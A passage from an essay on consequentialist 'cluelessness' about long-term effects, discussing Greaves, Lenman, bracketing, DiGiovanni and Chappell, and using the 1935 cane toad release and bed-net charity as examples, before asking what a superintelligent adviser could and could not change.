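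Waiting would have cost the growers money, but the harm would not have been irreversible. Beetles had damaged their crops for fifty years, and one more season would not have ended the industry. Although nobody could have counted on it in 1935, another remedy did arrive. *Entomology in the service of the State* (Griggs, 2005) describes how growers widely adopted the insecticide benzene hexachloride in the 1950s, and how it protected the cane until Queensland banned it in 1987.

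### Effects that nobody will observe in time

A trial can measure what happens within a season or a few years, but some effects of an act appear only after centuries. In 2000 the philosopher James Lenman argued that such effects undermine consequentialism, the theory that the right act is the one with the best consequences. In *Cluelessness*, Greaves (2016) illustrates the problem with the example of someone who stops to help an old woman across a road.

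1. Stopping changes when both of them reach every later point on their way home, and this slightly delays or hurries other people.
2. Some of those people will conceive a child that day. A difference of a few seconds changes which sperm fertilises the egg, so a different child comes into existence.
3. Everything that child and its descendants do is then partly a result of the help. Some of it will matter far more than one safe crossing.
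4. Nobody can foresee these effects, so nobody can tell whether helping had better consequences overall than walking past.

Greaves argues that the effects of an act grow, because each changed life changes others, though some philosophers have replied that they fade like ripples on a pond. We also cannot expect the good and bad effects to cancel out. Suppose that helping is worth 1 and has 10,000 unforeseen effects, each equally likely to add or subtract 1. Their sum typically grows with the square root of their number, so here it will be around 100, positive or negative. The chance that helping turns out better than walking past is then only 50.4 per cent.

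Greaves argues that this is still no reason to walk past. For every story in which helping leads to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible one in which walking past does. The unforeseen effects cancel out on average, though not in any particular case, so helping is still worth 1 more than walking past. Like a trader's small advantage, this gain shows up over many acts. If the unforeseen effects are independent, 10,000 such acts have about an 84 per cent chance of doing good overall.

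Lenman objects that this reasoning relies on the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to possibilities when no evidence favours any of them. The principle can give contradictory probabilities for the same event. If a book's colour is unknown, the chance that it is red is one half when the possibilities are "red" and "not red", but much lower when every colour a book could be is a separate possibility.

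Greaves accepts that the principle fails as a general rule, but argues that some restricted version must be right because doctors rely on one when they interpret medical trials. She also argues that the principle clearly applies when two stories are exact mirror images. Mason (2004), in *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference*, likewise concludes that nobody can prove the principle independently but that practical reasoning requires it.

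Greaves thinks the serious cases are those of "complex cluelessness", in which people have specific reasons to expect large long-term effects in both directions and no clear way to weigh them. A charity that distributes bed nets against malaria saves children's lives at low cost. It also affects population size, and there are reasonable arguments that this will do good and that it will do harm. These arguments aren't symmetrical, so nothing justifies treating them as equally strong. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* disputes her distinction between these cases and less serious ones, and argues that the problem is worse than she believes.

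Greaves points out that choosing a career or deciding whether to go to war has the same structure. Most people make such decisions without much distress, and she leaves open how serious the problem is.

### Setting the unknown aside

*Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) puts numbers on a similar choice. A donor can pay for bed nets, which are worth 10 to a child, or grant a wish to a sick child, which is worth 1. The future is worth −100 if the world runs out of resources and 50 if it doesn't. If the donor grants the wish, the chance of running out is 30 per cent. If the donor pays for bed nets, the lives saved might affect that chance through population growth, and the donor can say only that it would be between 30 and 80 per cent.

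Granting the wish is therefore worth 6 on average, and the nets are worth anything from −60 to 15. The nets are better only if they raise the chance of depletion by less than six percentage points, and the donor has no good reason to assume either that they will or that they won't.

Kollin and colleagues propose bracketing, which means that the donor sets aside the effects he or she is clueless about. That leaves 10 against 1, so the donor buys the nets. The simpler of their two versions leaves out every beneficiary for whom the better option is unclear, but it can recommend an option that is worse whatever happens. Their preferred version uses the largest groups of beneficiaries for whom a comparison is possible. Both versions can rank three options in a circle, with each better than the next, and an agent that followed such a ranking naively could trade away value for nothing. Kollin and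 colleagues add rules for sequences of choices to prevent this.

The bed-net example at least lists the possible outcomes, but in 1935 nobody at the Bureau seems to have considered what would happen when a monitor lizard ate a toad. DiGiovanni (2026) calls such gaps unawareness and builds an argument on them in *Cluelessness*. He argues that to prefer one act because of its total consequences for everyone, a person needs some reason to expect that an ideal reasoner, able to add them up, would prefer it too. But people picture many outcomes only vaguely and others not at all, so any such comparison depends on arbitrary guesses. He concludes that concern for all consequences, however distant, gives no reason to prefer any act to another, but honesty and compassion can still guide people.

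DiGiovanni rejects the reply that unknown effects cancel out. Discovering a new effect should change what people expect of those they haven't discovered, so an exact balance is unlikely. One reader of DiGiovanni's post answered that cluelessness gives no reason to switch to another act, so people might as well do what they had planned. DiGiovanni says this leaves the plan without a justification.

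In *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness*, Chappell (2026) thinks DiGiovanni treats a hard question as an unanswerable one. Someone who is merely uncertain may still reach a reasonable judgement by investigating further. Chappell also argues that effects people know nothing about give no reason for or against an act, so the known reason to save a life still counts. He proposes that acts with good short-term effects are more likely than not to have good long-term ones. Few people think a nuclear war is as likely to benefit the distant future as to harm it.

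A reader objected that survivors of a nuclear war might become more peaceful, and that nobody has a track record of successful thousand-year judgements to show whose guess is better. The objection is fair for effects over a thousand years, but history provides some evidence about effects over decades. Researchers could check how often policies that looked good after five years still looked good after fifty.

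DiGiovanni accepts that intuition is reliable where people understand the mechanisms well and have often succeeded in similar situations, which is close to what Kahneman and Klein require of an expert. His argument therefore doesn't apply to most everyday decisions. He also considers responding by saving resources until the situation is clearer. By Arrow and Fisher's reasoning, this makes sense only if waiting will bring useful information before it is too late to act.

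### What greater intelligence could change

A superintelligence advising the Bureau could have compared Puerto Rico's rainfall with its beetle numbers, noticed that Queensland's beetles fly, and listed every native animal that eats frogs, mostly by working through existing records. It might also have found a way to make the release reversible. Mungomery's party collected 51 toads of each sex, so they could tell males from females. Releasing only adult males on a few farms would have tested the toads outdoors, and the experiment would have ended when they died, although a single misidentified female could have allowed them to breed.

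An adviser like this helps only if it looks for evidence against its own plan and the people in charge listen. The Bureau's scientists were competent, and The Conversation blames the release on a consensus that discouraged questions. An AI that relied on its first attempt, as the models in Epoch AI's tests did, might have released the toads too.

Greater intelligence could also help repair damage. In 2010 the Australian government was pessimistic about the methods people could foresee, but a superintelligence might design one they couldn't, such as a virus that kills only cane toads. Releasing the virus would be another irreversible act, though, and would need its own trials. Some of those would take years, because faster thinking doesn't make animals breed or viruses evolve any faster. A simulation could replace some trials, but only after observations had shown that it was accurate.

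A wider search would settle some questions about effects centuries away, perhaps including how bed nets affect population growth. It would also uncover considerations nobody has thought of yet, which could make the overall balance less clear. Even a superintelligence would have to choose before it could observe those effects, and it could not undo the act once they appeared.
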